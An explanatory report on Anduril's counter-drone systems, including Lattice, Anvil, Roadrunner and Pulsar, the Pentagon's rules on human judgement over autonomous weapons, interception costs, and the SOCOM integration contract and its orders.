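# Anduril's counter-drone systems: Anvil, Roadrunner and the Special Operations Command integrator contract

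## What problem are these systems built for, and how do the parts work together?

Anduril Industries is an American defence company, dating from 2017, with headquarters in Costa Mesa, California. It makes sensors, unmanned aircraft and weapons, along with the software that ties them together. One of its main businesses is counter-UAS work, which means detecting, tracking, identifying and stopping hostile drones. (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system, a drone together with its control equipment.)

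A sale to Kuwait, which the US State Department approved in June 2026 at an estimated $1.98 billion, illustrates the range of Anduril's counter-drone systems. Binnie's *US approves Anduril C-UAS sale to Kuwait* lists Sentry surveillance towers, the Pulsar electronic warfare system, Lattice command software, a mobile operations centre, and two interceptors: Anvil, a small quadcopter, and Roadrunner-M, a jet with a warhead.

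### Why cheap drones are hard to stop

Existing air defence missiles can destroy a drone, but each shot is expensive. The newest Patriot interceptor costs about $5.2 million, and a current Stinger, a short-range shoulder-fired missile, costs about $400,000, according to The War Zone's *Roadrunner Reusable Anti-Air Interceptor Breaks Cover*. Neither can be reused, so a defender who fires one at a hobby-sized quadcopter spends more than the drone is worth, even when the shot hits. Chris Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, argued at Roadrunner's launch in 2023 that armies should save Patriots for the threats that need them. Brose was promoting a cheaper product, but the Patriot price comes from the US Army's budget request.

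The number of interceptors matters as much as their price, because a launcher holds a limited number of missiles and an attacker with enough cheap drones can empty it. C-UAS Hub also describes swarms that leave operators with more targets than they can track. Operators have little time to respond. Small drones typically fly at 20 to 45 miles per hour, and at 45 a drone covers its last mile in 80 seconds.

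Jamming avoids the ammunition problem because it fires nothing, but it disrupts the link between drone and pilot, not the aircraft itself. A 2026 handbook from the Pentagon's Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF 401), which buys and coordinates defences against small drones, compares jamming to fog on a road, according to a summary in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems*. Some drones can avoid the jamming by changing frequency. Others need no link because they follow waypoints loaded before take-off or steer by recognising images. A drone on a fibre-optic cable still has a pilot, but its signals travel through the cable, where a jammer cannot reach them. Defenders can still jam or fake the satellite navigation signal used by a drone flying by waypoints, but this does not affect one that steers by camera.

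The alternatives have their own weaknesses. A laser can hit only one target at a time, and smoke or bad weather weakens it. At a joint exercise at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in October 2025, jammers sometimes lacked range, drones were hard to catch with nets, and troops with rifles had difficulty hitting them at night. In the U.S. Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 Publishes Counter-Drone Handbook*, Brigadier General Matt Ross, the task force's director, concluded that there is "no silver bullet" and called for a layered defence. Anduril says it can supply most of the layers and the software that runs them.

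### The five groups of drones

The layer that suits a given drone depends heavily on its size. The Pentagon sorts drones into five groups by weight, normal altitude and speed. The figures below for Groups 1 to 3 come from the U.S. Air Force policy directive *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019). Those for Groups 4 and 5 come from *Section 3. Large UAS (MGOW 55 Pounds or More)*, part of the guidance from the FAA, the civil aviation regulator.

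| Group | Weight | Normal altitude | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 lb (9 kg) or less | Below 1,200 ft above ground | Under 100 knots |
| 2 | 21–55 lb (up to 25 kg) | Below 3,500 ft above ground | Under 250 knots |
| 3 | Over 55 lb, under 1,320 lb (600 kg) | Below 18,000 ft above sea level | Under 250 knots |
| 4 | Over 1,320 lb | Usually below 18,000 ft above sea level | Any |
| 5 | Over 1,320 lb | Typically well above 18,000 ft | Any |

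The 55-pound threshold still applies. Braszko and Marvel take it from the April 2025 edition of joint doctrine in their handbook for the Center for Army Lessons Learned.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that in most Pentagon usage a "small" drone weighs under 55 pounds. Counter-drone policy also counts Group 3 drones as small, and these can weigh more than half a tonne. A drone that heavy is a very different target from a quadcopter, so a claim to defeat "small drones" means little unless the seller names the groups. Anduril offers Anvil against Groups 1 and 2.

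### One drone, from first contact to defeat

JIATF 401's field guide divides drone defence into four steps: detect the drone, track and identify it, defeat it, and report it (Nieberg, 2026, *Military publishes handbook on how to identify, react to, and hide*). Suppose a quadcopter is approaching a base that has Anduril's equipment.

Detection is automated. A Sentry tower carries radar, optical sensors and computers that process the data on site with machine-learning software, according to Warrior Maven. The cameras pan and tilt through a full circle, and Anduril has supplied standard-range and long-range versions to the Royal Australian Air Force, Janes reports. Anduril also has an infrared sensor called Wisp, which it acquired in 2021 by buying the sensor's maker, Copious Imaging of Massachusetts. Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, told Inside Defense that Wisp covers every direction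 and detects moving objects by their heat.

Wisp, an infrared sensor, only receives, so it avoids the transmissions that can give away a radar's position. Anduril says in *Wide-Area Infrared System for Persistent Surveillance* that Wisp cannot be jammed and that one person with a laptop can run it around the clock. However, JIATF 401 warns that hills, buildings, foliage and weather distort both infrared and radar readings. The sensors complement one another. Radar gives distance, direction and speed, while a camera can help determine whether the object is a drone or a bird. Radio receivers can pick up a control signal, but they cannot detect a drone that sends no signal.

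Several sensors may now be reporting the same quadcopter, so Lattice has to work out which reports belong together and merge them into one track. A briefing on the Oregon Legislature's website defines a track as a compilation of reports over time of where a drone or its control station is, usually drawn as a line or a row of dots. The operator then sees one object on the screen instead of a radar return, a hot spot and a radio bearing. A bad merge can make one drone appear as two, or two as one, and that error carries into later steps.

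The software then classifies the track, assigning the object to a category such as a type, a size group or a manufacturer. The Oregon briefing cautions that people use "classify" and "identify" interchangeably and mean different things by them. Anduril's description, published by IDGA, says the software automates detection, tracking and identification while human operators counter the threat. If "identify" means recognising a quadcopter, software could plausibly do it. Whether the quadcopter is hostile depends on who is flying it and why, since a hobbyist and a spy can fly identical aircraft.

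In December 2023, unidentified drones appeared on and off for 17 days over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia. The Air Force moved its F-22 fighters elsewhere before officials could determine what was flying, who was flying it, or why. Better sensors might have helped officials identify the drones, but would not have revealed why they were there.

In the fullest public account of the sequence, a person decides whether a drone is hostile. The account describes a November 2023 demonstration at Jackass Flats, near the Nevada National Security Site, which Bloomberg observed and The War Zone retold. A Sentry tower spotted a target drone and sent its speed and trajectory to Lattice. The test pilot looked at the imagery, manually marked the drone as hostile and launched a Roadrunner-M, which began sending its own sensor data back to Lattice. The pilot then gave a separate command to engage. A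 proximity sensor scored the interception, so the aircraft could return and land.

The Marine Corps describes much the same sequence for the system it is installing at its bases. According to Marine Corps Systems Command's *PM GBAD successfully demonstrates kinetic interceptor capability* (2026), Lattice fuses the sensor data, and once a track is labeled "hostile," the operator uses the software to defeat the drone. Anvil follows its target autonomously but needs a human command to intercept it. The Marine account does not specify who or what applies the label.

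The operator also chooses the weapon. Lattice raises the alert and presents options, as Janes' *UK Strategic Command explores AI-based force protection under Project TALOS* describes for a British version of the system. The options are broadly non-kinetic defeat, mainly jamming, and kinetic defeat, meaning a collision or an explosion. JIATF 401 treats physical destruction as a last resort because it carries the greatest risk to people and property nearby, a concern that matters more over an American town than at a desert outpost.

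An operator facing one target, as in Nevada, has time to look at a picture and press a button twice, but marking twenty targets by hand could become the slowest part of the chain. An Army programme called Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver is meant to let one operator handle several threats at once, partly by automating fire control. JIATF 401's handbook limits artificial intelligence to sorting data and flagging anomalies, and states that AI "does not counter drones. People do." The programme and the handbook can be compatible on paper, but it is harder to say how much judgement a person really exercises when the software has already sorted, ranked and paired every target.

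### Connecting other companies' equipment

Most customers already own some equipment. A base may have one firm's radar and another's jammer, with separate data formats and screens. Lattice is meant to collect readings from all of this equipment and send orders back to it. Luckey said in 2023 that Anduril had already connected Lattice to many air defence systems and radars, and that Roadrunner could also take cues from another organisation's network. The British project required Anduril to work with SAPIENT, the Ministry of Defence's own software for linking sensors. Anduril also lists several outside command systems that can use Wisp.

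The best public test of this claim took place at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Next Gen Defense reports that over seven days Anduril connected a sensor and a weapon that were new to Lattice, and that the combination destroyed four out of four drones. The Army confirmed in October 2025 that Anduril had won the competition, but its announcement gives no score (Ames, 2025, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*). Four shots are a small sample, since a system that hit only half the time would still go four for four once in every sixteen attempts on average. The seven days are more useful evidence because they bear directly on how quickly Lattice can integrate unfamiliar equipment.

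In March 2026, JIATF 401 adopted Lattice as the common command system for counter-drone work across the Pentagon and partner agencies. Scher (2026), writing for the task force in *Joint Interagency Task Force spearheads contract, unifies drone defenses*, attributes the decision to equipment that could not share data. The first order was worth $87 million, according to COTS Journal's *IATF-401 Selects Lattice as Enterprise Tactical Command and Control Platform for C-UAS*. It falls under an Army-wide contract with Anduril worth up to $20 billion, which the U.S. Army (2026) describes as a maximum, not committed money.

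This arrangement is awkward because Anduril now supplies the software through which rival sensors and interceptors must connect, while also selling its own. The Army says the contract will not replace competition in future programmes. Equal treatment for rivals inside Lattice will depend on how openly Anduril runs the connections, which cannot be judged from a contract announcement.

### What Pulsar does

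Pulsar scans the radio spectrum for signals that resemble a drone's, estimates where they come from and can then jam them. Anduril (2024) introduced it as a family of systems for countering small and medium-size drones, among other threats.

Anduril most emphasizes how fast Pulsar can learn a new signal. Drone makers change radios and frequencies to escape jammers, so a jammer that can recognize only last year's signals loses its value. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Reveals 'Pulsar' family of AI-Learning Electronic Warfare Systems*, Anduril manager El-Akkad explained that machine-learning software picks out suspicious activity and identifies it. Anduril then develops a way to detect and counter it and loads that onto Pulsar units in "hours or days or weeks". An update within hours would matter to a unit under daily attack, which a wait of weeks would leave exposed for much of a campaign.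 No update of this kind helps against a drone already on its way in.

The Marine Corps awarded Anduril $15.7 million in September 2026 to equip its amphibious armoured vehicles with Pulsar-L, a compact version of Pulsar. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Marine Corps awards Anduril nearly $16M for Pulsar-Lite EW system* that Marine officials said it could defeat Group 1 and 2 drones and that no other product fitted the vehicle's limits on space, weight and power. Deliveries start in January 2027. US Special Operations Command, which equips and directs American special operations forces, already uses Pulsar-L.

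### From watching drones to stopping them

Anduril began with its Sentry towers. Luckey says the first Sentry customers liked being able to see drones, then asked for a way to deal with them. The systems they could buy at the time were, in his words, "very, very expensive" and short on ammunition. Brose said the company's counter-drone work began about five years before Roadrunner's launch, which puts it around 2018. He said Anduril also built interceptors because more drones were flying autonomously, and ordinary jammers could not stop them.

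A founder told this story at a product launch, and it makes the product look good, but it does fit the product line. According to Anduril (2025), the kit it delivered to US Northern Command combines a mobile Sentry, Wisp and Pulsar with Anvil, which physically intercepts drones. Demarest describes the basic Anvil as a drone that launches from a box on the ground, receives commands through Lattice and brings down its target by ramming it.

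## How do Anvil and Roadrunner stop a drone, who decides to fire, and what does it cost?

Once Lattice has a track worth investigating, an operator can launch one of two interceptors. Anvil is a battery-powered quadcopter for stopping drones of up to 55 pounds. Roadrunner is a jet about five feet tall, built by Anduril for larger targets, from attack drones to full-size aircraft.

### Anvil

Anvil sits in a container called a Launch Box, which can stand anywhere on a base. When Lattice cues it, Anvil takes off and flies itself towards the target. It then sends back video so that a human operator can confirm what the object is, according to the company text in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Announces Anvil-M Munition Variant Of Interceptor Platform*. Anvil strikes only "once authorized", according to *Anvil Autonomous C-UAS Kinetic Defeat*, a product page from the distributor Noble.

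Anduril unveiled Anvil, a quadcopter then called Interceptor, in October 2019. Murison put its speed at more than 100 miles per hour in *Anduril’s Interceptor* (2019). Anvil rams its target from underneath. The Verge's *Watch Anduril’s Anvil take down an off-the-shelf drone in midflight* (2019) explained that the rotors and all the parts it needs for flight sit low in the body, so the top takes the blow and the aircraft has a chance of flying home. The battery and motors suit short, fast flights rather than long patrols. Anduril's footage from that month shows Anvil knocking down a fixed-wing drone and a quadcopter that looks like a DJI Phantom, a popular consumer model.

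The timing can be tight. Suppose a drone is a mile away and approaching at 45 miles per hour. An Anvil that launches at once and flies at 100 miles per hour would meet it after about 25 seconds, roughly 0.7 miles out. If the operator takes 30 seconds to decide, the two would meet a little over 0.4 miles out. These estimates ignore the time Anvil needs to climb and accelerate. The fastest Group 2 drones are harder to stop because, at 250 knots, they cover a mile in under 13 seconds. An Anvil flying at its 2019 speed could cross the path of one, but could not catch up after a miss.

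PetaPixel's *Watch Anduril's Battering-Ram Drone Knock Other Drones Out of the Sky* (2019) raised three doubts about the footage. A falling drone could injure someone below, a pilot might dodge an attacker that always comes from underneath, and nobody outside the company knew how many collisions an Anvil could take. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, addressed only the last of these. He wrote that the interceptor "almost always survives and returns to base" (quoted in New Atlas' *Oculus co-founder steps into anti-drone tech with The Interceptor*), but added that planners should assume one interceptor per target. That advice is sensible even if the survival claim is true, because an Anvil that returns with a flat battery can't stop the next drone in the same attack. A base that expects ten drones at once therefore needs at least ten Anvils.

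In October 2023 Anduril added Anvil-M, which carries an explosive charge and a fire-control module to arm and detonate it. The company said it would work more reliably against faster Group 2 drones, presumably because an explosion can stop a drone without a direct hit. The charge also creates more danger on the ground, so it is harder to call Anvil-M "low-collateral", as Anduril does the ramming version.

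### Roadrunner

Luckey unveiled Roadrunner on 30 November 2023, after about two years of development. Anduril makes the aircraft's two small turbojets itself. Luckey told FlightGlobal that no existing engine met the project's needs for cost, size and performance. Roadrunner is stored in a "nest", a climate-controlled box that also serves as its launch pad and checks its condition. Anduril says a nest can go months without a visit from a technician. Roadrunner takes off vertically, so it does not need a runway.

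Roadrunner can fly to an area and circle there while the operator studies its imagery. The operator can then order an attack or recall it. If recalled, it lands upright on four fold-out legs, and Luckey says it can refuel and take off again within a couple of minutes. Chris Brose, Anduril's strategy chief, calls this the ability to "launch without regret", and told Defense One (2023) that it changes "shot doctrine", meaning the rules for when to fire and how many weapons to use. Firing an ordinary missile uses it up, whereas an operator can launch Roadrunner on a suspicion and decide later whether to attack.

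An attack still destroys Roadrunner-M. A proximity fuse sets off its warhead when it gets close enough to the target, so it can be reused only after a flight that ends without a detonation. Luckey has said that a future version will be able to destroy a target and still land.

Roadrunner is poorly suited to the drones Anvil targets. In DefenseScoop's *Anduril develops new Roadrunner drones that it says can perform air defense*, Luckey placed the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone, "at the low end" of suitable targets. The high end includes Group 4 and 5 drones and crewed aircraft.

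In the November 2023 demonstration in Nevada, a proximity sensor registered the interception, with no live explosion. The aircraft then flew back and took about a minute to lower itself onto a small concrete pad, according to the Bloomberg passage on the blog Isegoria.

The real warhead also works by proximity, so the sensor was a fair test of whether Roadrunner could get close enough, but not of whether the blast would have brought the target down. The Los Angeles Times' *This new AI-powered drone is both a bomb and a boomerang* describes an Anduril video of a kill, in which a Roadrunner hits a drone resembling the large American Reaper and is destroyed on impact. But companies choose which clips to release, and viewers cannot tell how many attempts came before.

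At the launch, Anduril withheld Roadrunner's range, endurance, top speed, maximum altitude and warhead size. It said only that the aircraft reaches "high subsonic" speed, somewhat below the speed of sound. In its press release, Anduril claimed that Roadrunner has ten times the one-way effective range of similar products, three times the warhead capacity and three times the manoeuvrability under G-force. The War Zone pointed out that it is unclear which products Anduril had in mind, so nobody outside the company can check these claims.

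### Who decides to fire

A person gives the order to attack in both the Nevada demonstration and Marine Corps Systems Command's account of Anvil. But in early coverage, New Atlas described autonomous and manual modes and mentioned human verification only for the manual one, while Murison reported that attacks needed permission from people on the ground. Matt Grimm, an Anduril co-founder, said in an article carried by BusinessDay that he could not imagine a scenario "when humans are taken out of the loop".

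Pentagon policy does not require a person to approve each shot. The governing document, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a senior official in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called Pelini "simply wrong". Both were discussing the 2012 version of the directive, but the 2023 revision did not add such a requirement.

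The directive's definitions turn on who selects the target:

- A **semi-autonomous** weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Software may still find and rank targets, time the shot and steer the weapon.
- An **autonomous** weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator.
- An **operator-supervised autonomous** weapon also selects its own targets, but its design lets a person step in and stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable.

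According to public descriptions, both Anvil and Roadrunner-M are semi-autonomous, because a person picks the target. The Pentagon has not made public how it classifies them. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review process under Directive 3000.09.

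The definition of a specific target group matters for drone swarms because it includes a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not a general type of aircraft. An operator would therefore seem to be using a semi-autonomous weapon when selecting thirty drones on the screen and sending interceptors after all of them, but not when telling the system to attack any Shahed that turns up.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before they enter service. One exception covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed installation against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave too little time to respond or involve too many weapons at once. To qualify, the weapons must target equipment. A similar exception covers the defense of ships and other crewed platforms, and another covers non-lethal, non-kinetic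 force against equipment, which seems to include jamming a drone.

So the Pentagon could let Anvil choose its own targets over a base under attack without the senior review, provided that an operator could stop it. Testing and legal review would still be required. Roadrunner fits the exception less well, because the exception is for "local defense" and Anduril advertises the jet as able to intercept distant threats. Roadrunner can also attack crewed aircraft, which would be hard to treat as equipment.

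These rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell in early September, but no newer text appears to be public as of early December, and the Congressional Research Service lists January 2023 as the latest revision. Just Security wants the update to tighten the definitions because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons with operator-supervised ones. *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that selects targets and directs the force, as well as the munition. That would matter a good deal for Anduril, because an Anvil that only goes where Lattice sends it could be semi-autonomous even if Lattice selected the target.

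The main argument for automatic engagement is that a large attack would otherwise require too many human operators. Brose told reporters that defending against attacks in high volume requires fewer people per aircraft and more autonomy on board, though he said Anduril was "at the very beginning of that journey". Bloomberg reported that the company wants one operator to manage dozens of Roadrunners, whereas many other counter-drone weapons need about a dozen people. The CSIS paper argues more broadly that human operators will not be able to keep up with the data or the pace of decisions. Another argument for automation is moral, since the usual target is an unmanned machine and a mistaken shot at a drone is less grave than one at a person.

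The Pentagon's current leaders are also pushing for speed. In a memo dated 5 November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo covers approvals for buying and fielding equipment, not individual shots, but having to record every refusal gives officials a reason to refuse less often.

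One reason to have a person decide whether to fire is that a spy's drone is hard to tell from a hobbyist's. An automated system can also repeat a mistake across many targets before anyone notices. Having a person supervise the system does little to prevent such mistakes when a drone is 13 seconds away, because the supervisor barely has time to understand the situation, let alone overrule the system.

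Critics also worry about what the technology could lead to. Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said of the original Interceptor in 2019 that such technologies are "very rarely used as intended". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of autonomous weapons in general. These objections have force because the same tracking and homing software could be used in weapons that target people, but neither shows that ramming an unmanned quadcopter is wrong.

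The two sides disagree less than they seem to about how to handle a single drone. Both interceptors can take off before anyone has decided to attack, so a base could automate the launch and have a person decide whether to attack during the flight. A false alarm would then use up some fuel or battery charge. This wouldn't work in a large attack, when one operator would have to check dozens of video feeds in the same few seconds. The directive's exception was written for such attacks, in which a human veto provides the least control.

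### What an interception costs

Roadrunner's cost per launch depends on how often it returns. Suppose, for illustration, that each one costs $300,000 and an operator launches ten, of which three detonate and seven return. The operator loses $900,000 of interceptors, compared with $3 million if none had returned. The loss averages $90,000 per launch, so a single-use interceptor priced below that would be cheaper, even before counting Roadrunner's fuel and upkeep.

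More generally, a disposable rival breaks even with Roadrunner when its price equals the price of a Roadrunner multiplied by the share of launches that end in a detonation. If that share is one in ten, the rival has to cost less than $30,000 to be cheaper, but reuse saves nothing if every launch ends in a detonation.

This comparison assumes that the defender would have fired all ten disposable interceptors. A crew armed with ordinary missiles might wait until it was sure and fire only three, and then any missile under $300,000 would be cheaper. But the crew may not have time to wait. Roadrunner therefore makes the most financial sense at a base where alarms are frequent and mostly false, and the least in a mass attack, where nearly every target is real.

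The $300,000 figure is a guess within the range Anduril has given. Luckey put the price in the "low hundreds of thousands of dollars" in 2023 and expected it to fall. Fortune (2024) reported a $250 million Pentagon contract for one of Anduril's interceptor systems. That order covered about 500 Roadrunners along with other equipment, which implies a rough upper bound of $500,000 each. At that price, the break-even point in the example rises to $150,000.

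Cheaper competitors have since appeared. *X-Bow out to tackle cost quandary with sub-$100,000 drone interceptor* (Simkins, 2026) describes Buckler, a supersonic interceptor for Group 3 drones from the rocket-motor maker X-Bow. The table compares its advertised price with those of older weapons and the Shahed.

| Item | Reported price each | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 interceptor | About $4 million; $5.2 million for the newest version | Simkins; The War Zone |
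| Stinger missile | About $400,000 | The War Zone |
| Roadrunner | "Low hundreds of thousands" | The War Zone |
| Buckler | Under $100,000 | Simkins |
| Shahed-136 attack drone | About $35,000 | Simkins |

The most useful price comparison for Roadrunner would be with Raytheon's Coyote, a jet-powered drone interceptor already in US service. The War Zone and FlightGlobal both treat Coyote as Roadrunner's natural rival, but neither gives its price.

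Roadrunner is cheaper than a Patriot missile, but at $300,000 it costs more than eight times as much as the $35,000 Shahed it destroys. Defenders may accept that ratio to save a hangar full of fighter jets, though it becomes hard to sustain over months of mass attacks. X-Bow's $100,000 Buckler would match Roadrunner's cost per launch if a third of Roadrunner flights ended in a detonation, and would be cheaper in heavier fighting, when a larger share would detonate. Both prices are company claims, and a Buckler, unlike a Roadrunner, can't be recalled after a false alarm.

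Ramming drones with other drones, as Anvil does, may be the cheapest approach. Luckey says Anduril was the first company to build and ship a drone that works this way. In a June 2026 post covered by Defence Blog's *Anduril founder calls Ukraine’s drone interceptor output extraordinary*, he wrote that Ukraine now makes tens of thousands of interceptor drones a month. Many of them target Shaheds, a class of target for which Anduril offers the much more expensive Roadrunner. *Anduril Unveils Steelfin Family Of Modular Surface-To-Air Missiles* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Anduril has since added Steelfin, a family of surface-to-air missiles that uses common components in different configurations for different threats.

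## What did Special Operations Command buy, and what did the contract lead to?

On 19 January 2022, US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) awarded Anduril contract H92402-22-D-0001. It was the company's largest contract at the time, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Nabs Record Award To Provide Counter-UAS To SOCOM*. The contract lets SOCOM order up to $967,599,957 of counter-drone equipment and services, but SOCOM committed only $1,096,092 at the start.

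That gap is normal for an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract, which sets the terms and a maximum. The customer then buys through separate task orders and commits ("obligates") money as it places them. The work is expected to end on 19 January 2032, according to the Pentagon's award notice in *H9240222D0001*, an entry in HigherGov's commercial database of federal contracts. GovCon Wire's *Anduril Wins $968M SOCOM Counter-UAS Tech Integration Contract* (2022) wrongly gives the end date as January 2023.

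### From prototype to production

The contract grew out of a competition to build a prototype. SOCOM already had a programme to develop and test counter-drone prototypes in 2019, according to a briefing by its manager at the time (Oliver, *SOF Counter Unmanned Aerial Systems*). The command later invited proposals for a prototype project to find a "systems integration partner" and received twelve.

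The law behind the award, section 2371b of title 10 of the US Code, lets the Pentagon give the winner of a prototype competition a production contract without a second competition if the prototype succeeds. This saves a lot of time, but firms compete before much of what the customer will eventually buy exists. Roadrunner, for example, had barely entered development when SOCOM signed.

### What an integration partner does

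An integration partner connects equipment from many makers into one working system and keeps it up to date. According to Cooper's 2022 SOCOM slides, *Counterproliferation & CUAS*, the command looks for gaps in its defences, assesses sensors and weapons that might fill them, and fields the ones it adopts through Anduril. The command describes itself as "sensor and effector agnostic", meaning it does not favour any one maker's detectors or weapons. Oliver's 2026 version, *PEO SOF Warrior Overview*, still names Anduril as the partner and lists the suppliers of sensors and effectors only as "various". It also schedules operational tests about twice a year, which gives new products a regular opportunity to be adopted.

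Anduril's duties include continuous software updates, new technology of its own, and the integration of other firms' equipment "at no additional cost to the customer", as the company put it in C4ISRNET's *US Special Operations Command picks Anduril to lead counter-drone integration work*. However, HigherGov's *H9240222D0001-H9240225FE027* lists a separate $3.3 million order that SOCOM placed for "integration sprints" in September 2025. The promise may cover only routine work, but SOCOM does seem to pay extra for some integration.

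The contract also allows Anduril to provide protection as a service, according to Monch's *Billion-dollar Integration Partner*. Typically, a customer buying such a service pays for a period of coverage, and the company supplies the equipment and keeps it running. That could suit a command that needs to defend a temporary camp for six months but won't need the towers afterwards.

### What SOCOM ordered

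SOCOM sorts its equipment into three kinds: fixed-site, vehicle-mounted, and "dismounted", which is for troops on foot. The table shows ten of the orders under the contract, with HigherGov's figures for their maximum value.

| Order | Placed | Value | HigherGov record |
|---|---|---|---|
| "EFS-Lite" packages | November 2024 | $19,653,457 | H9240225F0002 |
| Dismounted hardware | August 2025 | $14,158,924 | H9240225FE022 |
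| One year of operations and upkeep | August 2025 | $64,812,677 | H9240225FE017 |
| Integration sprints | September 2025 | $3,300,000 | H9240225FE027 |
| Pulsar-Lite test hardware | October 2025 | $789,178 | H9240226FE001 |
| Maritime radar optimization | December 2025 | $1,313,523 | H9240226FE011 |
| "AFSOC Passive Kit" | January 2026 | $3,106,921 | H9240226FE013 |
| Software licences for dismounted systems | April 2026 | $2,461,065 | H9240226FE021 |
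| "NORTHCOM Kit#3" | April 2026 | $8,233,355 | H9240226FE024 |
| "Ghost Shield" | April 2026 | $85,785,300 | H9240226FE027 |

EFS presumably stands for "expeditionary fixed site", SOCOM's name for its fixed-site kit, and AFSOC is Air Force Special Operations Command. The ten orders total about $204 million, roughly a fifth of the contract's ceiling, so they are examples and may not be typical.

The one-year operations order is worth nearly twice as much as the EFS-Lite and dismounted hardware orders combined, and HigherGov estimates that it pays for the equivalent of 279 full-time staff. The price of a tower or interceptor therefore leaves out much of the cost of running these systems.

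Ghost Shield is the largest of the ten orders, and it is unclear from its public record what SOCOM bought. It was probably equipment, because SOCOM filed the order under the same product code as the EFS-Lite and dismounted hardware orders, while the upkeep and integration orders carry a code for technical services. SOCOM obligated the full amount at once, and the order was due to end on 24 November 2026.

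Other parts of the military also use the contract. HigherGov attributes the Northern Command order to a "Lifecycle Management Center", not to SOCOM, and its summary of the whole contract mentions support for Army and Navy operations.

### Has spending passed the ceiling?

Less than five years into the ten-year contract, recorded spending is above the listed maximum. HigherGov's record, last modified on 30 July 2025, describes two totals as obligated. One is $985,398,638, about $18 million above the maximum, and the other is $1,011,701,474, about $44 million above it. The difference between them matches, to within a dollar, the amount HigherGov lists as "funded backlog", so the larger total appears to be the value of the orders placed and the smaller one the money obligated so far. Nine of the ten orders in the table came after July 2025, so the total may now be higher.

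It isn't clear whether SOCOM raised the ceiling. According to HigherGov, exceeding a ceiling can block further orders, but the government often amends ceilings and sometimes fails to update the public record. The only amendment HigherGov lists moved the last date for orders from 13 to 19 January 2032. SOCOM was still placing large orders in April 2026, and an unrecorded increase would be the simplest explanation, but none has been publicly confirmed.

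By the date of that record, about three and a half years after the award, obligations had reached $985 million. That is about $280 million a year, nearly three times the $97 million a year that would have spread the contract's ceiling over a decade. SOCOM probably did not pay for all of this from its own equipment budget. Its fiscal 2025 request included $358.3 million for the procurement line that contains its counter-drone programme, according to HigherGov's *Warrior Systems <$5M*, and that line also covers night-vision gear, satellite terminals and much else.

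### Roadrunner and the unnamed buyer

When Anduril unveiled Roadrunner in late 2023, it said it had an American customer but would not say who. Reporters quickly found signs that it was SOCOM. 404 Media found a procurement record showing that the command had paid more than $10 million for "Roadrunner". Breaking Defense's *Anduril unveils VTOL Roadrunner-Munition for aerial defense, one US customer buying in* (2023) cited SOCOM's fiscal 2024 budget request for $19 million to "accelerate" a Roadrunner for use against Group 3 drones. The War Zone reported that military briefing slides from earlier in 2023 also listed "Road Runner" as a SOCOM counter-drone programme.

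This evidence strongly suggests that SOCOM was an early customer, and perhaps the first. Anduril says it developed Roadrunner with its own money, but C4ISRNET (2024) reported that SOCOM awarded it $12.5 million for Roadrunner in 2022, a year before the launch. Both could be true if SOCOM was buying early aircraft or tests while Anduril paid for the design.

In October 2024, Anduril announced a much larger order, worth $249,978,466, for more than 500 Roadrunner-Ms and additional Pulsar units, with deliveries from late 2024 to the end of 2025, according to the company text in Frag Out Magazine's *Anduril Awarded Air Defense Production Contract with DoD*. A spokesperson declined to name the buyer, citing security concerns, and would not confirm whether the order fell under the SOCOM contract. The company said only that the equipment would serve several military services in "priority regions".

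SOCOM is a plausible but unconfirmed buyer. It had already paid for Roadrunner, it had a contract for this kind of purchase, and an order of that size would help explain why spending reached the ceiling so early. But none of the ten orders in the table matches this one in amount or date, and no public record ties it to contract H92402-22-D-0001.

### The Army agreement

In March 2026 the Army signed its own agreement with Anduril, worth up to $20 billion. It runs for five years, with an option for five more, and replaces more than 120 separate procurement actions. The dollar figure caused some confusion, and Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, told reporters that "there's no money attached to it," according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards Anduril counter-drone task order* (2026). He compared the agreement to an ordering guide from which any federal buyer can choose Anduril products.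 Terms and prices are already negotiated, and discounts grow as the government spends more.

The first order was JIATF 401's $87 million purchase of Lattice, less than half a percent of the agreement's ceiling. It is also small compared with the more than $600 million that the task force had committed to counter-drone work by early April (Scher, *Joint Task Force commits more than $600 million*, 2026). The order could still have a large influence, because Lattice becomes the common platform for any system bought through the government's counter-drone marketplace, according to Defense One's *Anduril secures $87M contract for a common counter-unmanned C2 program* (2026).

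Four years of orders from SOCOM, a demanding customer, probably helped Anduril's case, but officials gave other reasons for their decision. In DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril $20B contract with an eye toward counter-drone capabilities* (2026), Brigadier General Matt Ross said that the task force's own testing had shown the need for a common system and that a visit to Ukraine had confirmed it.

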